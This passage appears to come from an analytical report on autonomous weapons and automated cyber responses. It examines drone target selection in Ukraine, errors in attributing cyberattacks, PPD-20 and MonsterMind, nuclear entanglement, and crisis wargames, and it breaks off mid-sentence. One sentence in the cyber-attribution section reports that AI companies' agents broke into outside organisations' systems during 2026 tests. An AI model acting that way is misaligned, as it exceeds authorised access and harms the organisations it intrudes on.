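Terminal autonomy is appealing because it is cheap and seems to work. According to CSIS figures reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, small attack drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time without autonomous guidance and 70–80% of the time with it. That reduces the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than 1.5. One Ukrainian company sells a suitable module for $50 to $100.

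CSIS based its findings on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. The makers sell guidance modules, so they have an interest in reporting good results, and soldiers with better equipment may also be better trained or choose easier targets. A hit rate also depends on which launches it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, jamming stops 40 before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The hit rate is 75% if the unit counts only drones that began tracking, but 45% if it counts every launch. Guidance probably helps a great deal, since the drone no longer needs a link once it is tracking its target, but the reported hit rates don't measure that effect as a controlled trial would.

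They also don't measure whether the drone hit the right thing. A tracker that switches to a similar truck still scores a hit.

### Following a target and choosing one

With terminal autonomy, a person has looked at a particular vehicle and decided to attack it, usually only seconds before the drone strikes.

A drone that chooses its own target searches an area for anything that fits a description, such as "military truck", and attacks what its software identifies as a match. The person who launched it may never learn what it found. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the difference between these drones and those that finish an attack under jamming is smaller than most policymakers want to admit, because the latter can already navigate and strike without help.

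He is right about the engineering, since the same camera and processor can do both jobs. But the human decision is very different, because a pilot who marks a truck can notice the ambulance beside it.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, news outlets began to report that Ukrainian drones had found and killed Russian soldiers without human control. All these reports rely on one source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies a New Scientist article of 10 June as the original report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy spoke to the magazine at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted.

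Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones had no video feed or other connection, and were to attack anything they found in a set area. Piloted drones were flown in afterwards to check the result, which he gave as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the trial.

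Retellings have made it unclear how the drones lost contact. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drones "were cut off" from their communications link, which sounds like jamming, and leaves out that the test took place two years earlier. In Small Wars Journal's version, the drones cut the link themselves. That makes the episode a planned test of target selection, not of how a drone behaves when it loses contact unexpectedly.

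The evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology, he spoke two years after the event, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. A piloted drone that arrived later could have filmed bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front, artillery or other drones might have caused the damage. Such footage also would not show what the ten drones had ignored or nearly attacked.

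The claim is still plausible. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but that is hard to reconcile with the sale of terminal guidance modules.

If the account is true, it may not be the first case of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones in Libya could attack without a data link, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

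### A drone without an antenna

The second report of 2026 is supported by physical evidence. On 6 July a small Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

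They told him that Russian operators had chosen the gas station and that the drone was to choose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, when it arrived. It had no antenna to receive an operator's signals. It carried a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Because the Russians had not encrypted the computer, investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone compared with the view from its camera to stay on course. They could also examine code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise. Meduza adds that about six drones flew together and that none transmitted a radio signal.

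A missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. The minicomputer shows that the drone could have run recognition software. Only the code indicates that the drone was meant to choose a target, and the description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

Reporters from Kramer's newspaper saw debris from two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. There is therefore good evidence that Russia was flying drones with no radio link and a computer capable of recognising targets. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, as Meduza points out, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claim that this drone was choosing a target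 is credible but depends on one side's investigators.

People had sent the drone to attack a gas station, a civilian site. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, so the deaths don't seem to have come from a wrong choice of target. A pilot with a working link might have steered past the building, but would still have been attacking a gas station.

This drone has no communications link. That protects it from jamming and leaves no signal that could lead the defenders to a pilot. It also means that nobody can call the drone back, so with these weapons there is no choice to make between a fail-safe and a fail-deadly default for lost contact.

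### What wartime figures leave out

Ukrainian officials have more reason to publicise a Russian machine that killed civilians than to discuss their own machines. Drone makers talk about successful tests. Wreckage is also a biased sample, because investigators can best study the drones that failed to explode.

Official counts leave out much of what happens to drones after jamming. ArmyInform's *The Enemy Attacked Ukraine with Several Types of Drones* (2026) gives the Ukrainian air force's figures for one night in February 2026. Of 129 attack drones, the defenders "shot down or suppressed" 112, and 15 hit something. The figure of 112 combines drones that gunners shot down with drones whose receivers were jammed, which may have flown on.

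Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces shoot down 110 Russian drones, another 66 disappear from radar* reports separate counts of the drones shot down and lost in a raid of 177 in February 2025. The air force lost track of the 66, which were decoys and made up more than a third of the raid, "without negative consequences". Some probably ran out of fuel over open country, but a drone that disappears from one country's radar can also appear on another's.

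### Drones that crossed borders

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine that involved more than 400. Polish and Dutch fighters shot several of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over the alliance's territory. Poland closed airports and asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which commits the allies only to talk. NATO then sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members but did not strike Russia.

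Governments disagreed about the cause. The Belarusian chief of staff said jamming had sent the drones off course and that Belarus had warned Poland they were coming. Russia denied planning to hit anything in Poland. Donald Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was not.

The number of drones alone can't show whether Russia meant to send them. It seems to support Tusk, because 20 separate accidents in one night would be a remarkable coincidence. But they may not have been separate, since one powerful jammer could send every drone on the same route off course.

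A few days later a Russian drone entered Romania. The pilots of two Romanian F-16s followed it but held their fire because of the risk to people below, and it flew back towards Ukraine. In August 2025 a drone had crashed in a field in Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted on its way to a target in Russia, and they treated the crash as an accident. The Polish and Estonian governments judged the foreign military drones on their territory largely by who had launched them.

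None of these three incidents led to an attack on the country that had launched the drones, which is limited evidence that a stray weapon need not widen a war. If each such incident had a one-in-three chance of leading to retaliation, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of the three did. Many of the drones in Poland were decoys without warheads, and none of the incidents killed anyone. NATO members also have unusually strong reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power.

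The technical failure also differed, because most long-range attack drones fly to coordinates set before launch. Jamming disrupts their satellite navigation, and there may be no command link to lose. Their owners usually cannot correct the course or even learn that it has changed. In 2009 the US Air Force knew where its Reaper was heading and had a fighter close enough to stop it at the border. In 2025 it was up to the countries the drones entered to stop them, and their pilots had to decide what to do without knowing whether the incursion was deliberate.

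## Official documents and leaks: automatic responses to cyberattack

A cyberattack can be harder to trace than a drone, which leaves a radar track and usually some wreckage when it crosses a border. The attack may pass through computers in several countries, and the last of them often belongs to someone who doesn't know an intruder is using it. The public record on how states respond is limited, consisting mainly of leaked or declassified orders and recent statements by officials.

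### Where a defender's own network ends

A defender under cyberattack has roughly five options:

| Response | Where it takes effect | What the defender needs to know | Who decides, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the hostile traffic | The defender's own network | That the traffic is harmful | Usually software |
| Isolate infected computers | The defender's own network | Which computers are infected | Often software |
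| Disable the server sending the attack | Somebody else's computer | Who owns the server and what else it does | People |
| Counterattack | The attacker's networks | Who ordered the attack | People |
| Use physical force | The attacker's territory | Who ordered the attack, and whether the harm justifies force | People |

Firewalls and similar programs block traffic that resembles a known attack, and security software can disconnect an infected computer from the others. Governments and companies accept these automatic responses because most mistakes are easy to undo. If a network handles 10 million connections a day and the software wrongly blocks one in 10,000, a thousand legitimate connections fail each day, and the people using them try again or complain.

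Isolation can be more disruptive. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations in several states ran dry. People made that decision, but software authorised to make it could do so in a second. On a military network, isolating a suspicious computer might itself cut the link between a radar and its missile battery.

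Disabling the server that is sending the attack means acting on somebody else's computer. The clearest public definition of the boundary between this and network defence is in the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive from October 2012, better known as PPD-20. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked it the following year. The directive defines network defence as work that a computer's owner does or consents to. If the government produces effects outside its own networks to stop an attack, it is conducting a "defensive cyber effects operation", which has stricter rules. The owner's consent matters more than the computer's location, so American engineers can clean a foreign hospital's server if the hospital invites them, but they need separate authority to break into a server in the United States.

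MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the US command is training AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of this work, and that he would give the agents more freedom as they proved reliable. A separate project is meant to produce agents that respond to intrusions on Army networks without waiting for an operator.

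According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, an Army adviser said existing software detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. That figure doesn't show how often the software flags harmless activity, which determines how much disruption an automatic response would cause. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents showing that the military also wants autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Eubank's statement suggests, however, that the Army has not yet let such agents attack without asking permission.

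### Seconds to detect, months to attribute

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military almost eight months later. After hackers crippled Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI took 25 days to name North Korea. Governments often know who was responsible before they announce it, because they have to protect their sources and agree on what to do. But even a few days is too long for a response that has to stop an attack in progress.

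Early guesses about who is behind a cyberattack can be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

Attackers can also plant evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a fragment that matched North Korean code. Security researchers found that the match was a forgery, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military officers with the attack.

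Doubt about who launched a cyberattack can prevent any response. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in a campaign known as Titan Rain. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the United States did not retaliate because the attack was hard to attribute. Even tracing an attack to the right computer may not show whether a government chose to launch it. In 2026, for example, AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

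A defender can block traffic without knowing who is attacking, and can wait to retaliate until the attacker is identified. Disabling the server that is sending the attack is the difficult case, because it helps only if the defender acts quickly, often before anyone has checked whose server it is.

### MonsterMind

In an interview with James Bamford that Wired published in August 2014, Snowden said the NSA was working on software called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated an attack and could counterattack without human involvement.

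Snowden's main objection was that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would need secret access to nearly all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

The NSA declined to discuss the details and said that Snowden should return to face the charges against him. No document about MonsterMind appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the agency built the program, or whether "firing back" meant destroying data or something milder, such as interrupting a connection. The claim deserves some weight because documents support many of Snowden's other disclosures, but it depends on his word alone.

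Later accounts have treated MonsterMind as established. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes it as a system that would detect and block attacks, and uses it as evidence that people are already willing to let computers retaliate. But blocking an attack isn't retaliation, and a system that only blocked traffic would not have endangered the hospital in Snowden's example.

### A hospital as the last visible hop

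An attacker in one country could break into a hospital's server in a second country and use it to send commands to an electricity company in a third.

The company's sensors detect the commands and record the hospital's address. The address is probably genuine. An attacker who only wants to flood a network can forge a return address, but one who needs replies has to use a computer that can receive them. The software would correctly identify the hospital's server as the machine sending the attack, but it would be wrong to treat the hospital or its government as responsible.

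Blocking the address stops the attack for the moment and does little harm to the hospital, which rarely needs to contact a foreign electricity company. The attacker then switches to another server. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) predicts that highly automated attacks will combine the attackers' own machines with machines they control without the owners' knowledge. If the attacker has 50 such servers and the company needs a minute to identify and block each one, the attack can continue for 50 minutes.

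Disabling the servers one at a time would take at least as long as blocking them. Finding the machine that controls all of them would be more useful, but the traffic reaching the company doesn't contain its address. Investigators need records from the hospital's server to find the previous computer in the chain. If the attacker has gone through three servers and each owner has a 70% chance of cooperating, investigators will reach the attacker only about 34% of the time. At two days per owner, the search would take almost a week.

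If an automatic system disables the hospital's server instead, it may be unable to detect from outside whether the server also stores scans or drug records. Skilled people also misjudge such effects. According to Snowden, the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack it in 2012, which temporarily crippled the country's internet access.

The government of the hospital's country investigates and correctly finds that a foreign military has broken into the hospital. If this government also has an automatic response system, that system may already have struck back. The original attacker has lost one stolen server and set two other countries against each other. An attacker who knew how the system worked might choose a hospital for that reason.

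These objections date back to at least 2001, when *Internet Attacks* warned that military "hack-back" could have unexpected technical consequences and would require permission from the countries whose routers it passed through.

### Retaliating on uncertain evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of deterrence when the defender cannot be sure who attacked. Several potential attackers each decide whether to attack one defender. The defender cannot see who attacked and receives only an unreliable signal, which may miss an attack, point to the wrong country or indicate an attack that never happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate and against whom, and wants to punish only the guilty.

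The defender's choice depends on how likely a suspect is to be guilty. In a simplified version of this choice, the defender gains B by punishing a guilty country and loses L by punishing an innocent one. Retaliation is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is greater than L/(B + L). If L is three times B, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure.

Take two suspects, Red and Blue, and evidence that points to the right one 80% of the time. If both attack equally often, Blue is guilty in 80% of the cases where the evidence points to Blue, and the defender retaliates. Now suppose Red attacks four times as often as Blue. Many of Red's attacks will produce evidence against Blue, and the probability that Blue is guilty when the evidence points to it falls to:

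(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.5

The defender no longer retaliates against Blue, so Blue can attack more safely. The model's central result is that when one country becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious and become more aggressive too. A defender therefore cannot work out how to deter each rival separately.

Better attribution can weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms strengthens it, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it, because each alarm then has more possible culprits. Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender who retaliates when 80% sure of the culprit adds a test that proves guilt in half of those cases and lowers the probability to 60% in the others. The average is still 80%, but the defender now retaliates only half as often, because 60% is below its threshold.

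The model gives some support to automatic retaliation, because Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters more attacks by committing to a strategy in advance. However, the best strategy does not always mean retaliating more after every signal. Punishment deters a country only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely. If a country faces an 80% chance of retaliation when it attacks and 10% when it doesn't, attacking adds 70 percentage points to its risk. An automatic system that also responds to weak evidence might raise those chances to 90% and 40%, so the country would suffer more retaliation but attacking would add only 50 points.

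*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the source of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. A system that strikes the last visible computer does nearly the opposite, because that computer's address is weak evidence of who is responsible. A system that waited for strong evidence would fit the advice better, but collecting it takes so long that automating the final step would save little time.

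The basic model ends with the defender's retaliation and leaves out any response from the country it retaliates against. Including that response would make punishing the innocent more damaging, and probably punishing the guilty too. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) proposes that states design cyber weapons whose effects they can scale back after use. If a hospital could get its server back within minutes, L would be smaller. The defender might then retaliate on weaker evidence, which would cancel part of the benefit.

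### Who may authorise a response

PPD-20 required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, serious economic damage or significant retaliation against the United States. It made an exception for "emergency cyber actions", which allowed the defense secretary, or another agency head with the right powers, to act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to get the president's approval. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions had a similar condition.

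The official first had to determine that the action was necessary to prevent imminent deaths or lasting national damage, and that network defence and the police could not do so in time. The action had to be nonlethal and no larger or longer than necessary. It also had to be unlikely to have significant consequences. The official therefore had to predict, perhaps within minutes, whether another country would retaliate, which is a political judgement and not something a sensor can measure.

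The White House also told agencies to make all reasonable efforts to identify the adversary and the target's owner and location. Agencies normally needed the consent of the country where the effects would occur, although when acting in self-defence they could notify it afterwards. Anyone who followed these rules would probably have discovered that the server belonged to a hospital. The directive doesn't mention automatic retaliation. A secretary might approve an action and leave software to carry it out, but it is unclear whether one decision could cover attacks that had not yet happened.

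President Trump scrapped PPD-20 in August 2018. Mitchell (2018), in *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions*, reports that Obama administration veterans were concerned, while supporters thought the change removed bureaucratic hurdles that had weakened deterrence. NSPM-13, which replaced PPD-20, is still secret. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, it let the Pentagon and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval. This moved the decision to people lower in the hierarchy, who could decide faster. No public evidence shows that it let software make the decision. The Biden administration reviewed the policy, and press reports in 2022 suggested that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority.

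No public document from 2025 or 2026 appears to replace NSPM-13. Trump signed the similarly named NSPM-12 in June 2026, but it covers the security of the government's own sensitive systems (HSToday, *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, 2026). In September, officials were reported to be preparing a strategy with more emphasis on offensive operations and AI (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, 2026).

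The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) allows vetted companies, under federal control, to hack foreign criminal groups. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) reports that the two officials in charge, from the Justice Department and Homeland Security, must approve operations in writing before a company acts. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as an armed attack. A company must stop if it finds it has hit an American or a computer in the United States, but this rule would not protect foreign bystanders outside the United States, such as a Russian hospital.

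*US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme excludes hackers who work for a state. Officials therefore need to know whether a group is working for a government before they approve an operation against it, and a state-backed group may look like an ordinary criminal gang.

Japan passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025. The law lets the government analyse technical data, such as addresses, about internet traffic passing through the country, without reading the messages. Police officers, or in more serious cases the armed forces, may break into a server being used for an attack and neutralise it, even if it is abroad. An independent panel must normally approve this in advance, but in an emergency officials can act first and notify the panel afterwards. Japan plans to have the whole system operating by 2027.

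The Japanese law deals directly with servers like the hospital's. Officials can neutralise a server without first identifying the attacker, so they can respond quickly. They must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad, which gives someone a chance to ask who owns it. The emergency exception may matter most in practice, since an attack serious enough to justify neutralising a server will often leave little time to convene a panel.

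### A blinded radar or a cut command link

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that states have mostly kept their retaliation for cyberattacks within computer networks and that military responses have been limited. AI could make a military response more likely just by increasing the number of attacks. If each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a military response, the chance of at least one is about 10% after a thousand attacks and about 63% after 10,000.

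A cyber-physical attack on a military sensor or command link is more dangerous than most because it looks like preparation for a larger attack. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. In Ukraine, the loss of contact was a sign of the coming invasion. The hack also accidentally cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, that used the same network.

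Suppose an early-warning radar goes blank during a crisis. A component may have failed, a spy may have damaged the software while copying data, or an enemy may be hiding a missile attack. Engineers could need days to find out which, but a missile could arrive in half an hour. The quickest check is to consult a different kind of sensor, such as a satellite.

If the second sensor is down too, the officers have good reason to suspect a common cause, because two independent sensors that each fail on one day in 200 would fail on the same day only about once in 110 years. But that cause could be a technical fault rather than an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In October 2010 an American launch centre lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, and the Air Force traced the problem to a circuit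 card.

A radar that shows false information may be worse than a blank one. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, describe Stuxnet, a worm that needed human help to enter an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but then manipulated data there without instructions from its makers. It damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet gives an officer in a crisis some reason to distrust even a radar screen that shows no threat.

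Under a fail-deadly rule, these ambiguities could lead to a launch. Suppose a country has 40 missile units, and ordinary faults cut each one off for more than ten minutes once every five years. If ten minutes of silence were enough to trigger a launch, faults alone would cause about eight launches a year. Perimeter also requires signs of nuclear explosions, which makes a mistake far less likely, as long as a cyberattack cannot falsify those signs too. Even a milder response, such as dispersing the units when contact is lost, can look like preparation for a launch.

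A fail-safe rule avoids these mistakes but lets an enemy disarm the units by cutting their links. Separate backup links reduce both dangers. Units can also respond to lost contact in ways that threaten nobody, such as switching to another radio or starting a generator.

### Entanglement

The attacker may not know that a system has a nuclear role. The physicist and nuclear policy scholar James Acton uses the term "entanglement" for this problem and others that arise when nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same systems. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he points out that American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles aimed at the United States but can also help defend against conventional missiles in a regional war. An enemy might attack the satellites, or the ground stations that receive their data, just to get its conventional missiles through, but American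 leaders would still lose part of their warning of a nuclear attack.

Acton describes several ways this could lead to nuclear war. The target may think the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons and is trying to blind it first. It may fear losing the ability to retaliate if it waits. Or it may want to limit the damage it suffers by destroying the enemy's nuclear forces while it still has the sensors to find them. The last two pressures can exist even if the target correctly understands why the enemy attacked.

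Cyber operations add a further uncertainty, which Acton discusses in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). An intruder who breaks into a network to spy on it can often use the same access to disable it. If technicians find malicious code in a nuclear command system during a crisis, they may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants to read messages or block them. The code may have been there for years, but finding it during a crisis makes it look like preparation for an attack.

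The United States has tried to deter attacks on its nuclear command system by warning that it might respond with nuclear weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, listed attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the country to consider such a response, and it did not exclude cyberattacks. The 2022 review dropped the list and referred more vaguely to a narrow range of attacks with strategic effects. Russia's published policy also allows for a nuclear response to attacks that would prevent its nuclear forces from retaliating.

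These policies leave the decision to leaders, so neither amounts to automatic retaliation. The threat may discourage an enemy who knows a target is part of the nuclear system, but it cannot discourage one who thinks a satellite station serves only conventional forces. Governments could reduce the risk of such a mistake by telling rivals which systems have nuclear roles, but that would also give them a list of targets. Moving nuclear orders onto separate links would be safer but expensive. Acton also recommends that governments assess the risk of escalation before they approve an operation against a system that might have a nuclear role. Software that responds within milliseconds could allow for this risk only if somebody had already identified the systems it must leave alone.

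## Experiments: people and language models in simulated crises

No cyberattack on a nuclear command system is known to have happened during a nuclear crisis, so there is little historical evidence for or against Acton's warning that one could push leaders into war. Researchers can simulate such a crisis in a game and change one condition at a time. The players have been officials, officers, students and, more recently, language models.

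### Players who fear for their command links

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game with 580 players, held online and at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. The players formed 115 teams, most with four to six members, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and nobody played the neighbour.

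The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about weaknesses in the two countries' nuclear command systems (NC3). Some teams learned that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Others had the same weapon to use against the neighbour. A third group had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Use of the cyber weapon, second scenario |
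|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Weapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Had none |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Had none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, which is roughly nine teams if the four groups were about the same size, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Chance alone would produce that pattern less than once in 500 times. The gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams, so it may be due to chance, and the small differences in nuclear alerts could be too.

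The vulnerable teams mostly avoided using nuclear weapons early, though many strategists expect early use from a country that might lose control of its weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that the weapons would work. These teams knew only that an attack was possible, and a president whose command links were failing one after another might decide differently.

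### Handing over the decision

More worryingly, Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the vulnerability by delegating nuclear launch authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. One team authorised subordinates to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

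The conditions in both plans are hard to apply. A technical fault can look like a successful attack on NC3, and a submarine captain out of contact may be unable to tell whether the war is lost. Eisenhower's instructions at least required both an attack and a lack of time or contact.

Delegation also removes a safeguard that worked in the game, because a commander acting alone on delegated authority would have no cabinet to overrule him. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

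The researchers found these plans in the teams' written answers but do not say how many there were, so readers cannot tell how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than the others. The game also had no false alarms or technical faults, so it can show that people are willing to delegate but not how often delegation would lead to a mistaken launch. The session took about three hours, whereas a real government would have time to hear objections from officers and engineers.

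Teams that announced their delegation hoped it would deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz tested that idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments on members of Parliament and the public in Britain. In a scenario where Russia invades Estonia, automated nuclear threats could be more credible than threats that people would have to carry out. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, calls the implications for crisis stability troubling (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The experiments support Schelling's argument about tying one's own hands, but respondents were judging a hypothetical threat.

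War on the Rocks warns that a third party could start a war between its enemies by hacking an automated launch system. So a team that automates because its network is vulnerable may be giving an intruder something more dangerous to control.

The teams with the cyber weapon were eager to use it, and a little over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their second plan. Many players thought a cyberattack on NC3 was less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert. But the team that delegated authority had made such an attack a trigger for nuclear retaliation. If that team had faced one with the cyber weapon, an attack that its opponent considered mild could have started a nuclear war.

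Teams described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in 43 of the second-scenario plans, and 19 of those plans combined the cyber weapon with other military attacks. The experiment's design probably encouraged such plans, because the researchers deliberately made the weapon more effective than a real one is likely to be. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, still describes the field's understanding of the subject as "rife with contradictory suppositions".

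### Machine speed and lost drones

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially an opponent's attempt to de-escalate.

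This is direct but limited evidence for the flash-war argument. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group using slower systems, so the players might have escalated anyway. Wong and colleagues recommended further games with other scenarios.

In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), teams of national security professionals responded to the simulated loss of an American military aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned teams to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft and kept the rest of the scenario the same. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's report of a talk he gave, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did.

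Such a clean split is more convincing with more teams. If each version had three teams, and three of the six were inclined to retaliate regardless of what they had lost, chance would produce this result 1 time in 20. With five teams in each version, and five of the ten inclined to retaliate regardless, it would do so 1 time in 252.

The players also considered what an aircraft would signal. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some teams chose a B-2 bomber over a similar uncrewed aircraft because risking a crew showed commitment. Many asked to send both. The article notes that Chinese or Russian officers might respond differently to losing a drone.

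Wong and colleagues found that autonomous systems could widen a conflict, while Lin-Greenberg found that drones could limit one. The results are compatible because Lin-Greenberg's players decided how to respond after learning that nobody had died. Software that retaliated within a second would limit its response in the same way only if its rules required it. A government could, for example, permit automatic fire at small drones but require approval before firing at anything large enough to carry a crew.

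### Supervisors who trust the machine

Human approval makes a weapon safer only if the supervisor checks the machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar task, and the paper cites the British inquiry into that accident.

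People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators less careful than no course. But this is a guess, because the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone.

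*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. It describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on a military population. The military group was less prone to automation bias, which the study attributes to training in decision-making and AI. Training may explain the difference, but people at a military academy also differ from the public in age, education and interest in the subject.

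This is more encouraging than John Hawley's account of Patriot crews, but it doesn't contradict him, because a short experiment cannot reproduce the effect of watching a machine be right day after day. *What is Human in Judgment?* also notes that senior officers can adopt a flawed system even if individual operators are careful, and proposes experiments with teams to test this.

Automation bias changes the earlier comparison of veto and approval rules. Suppose that supervisors who only need to stay silent miss 30% of misidentified targets instead of 10%, and the other error rates stay at 10%. If one supposed threat in 20 is a misidentification, the thresholds become:

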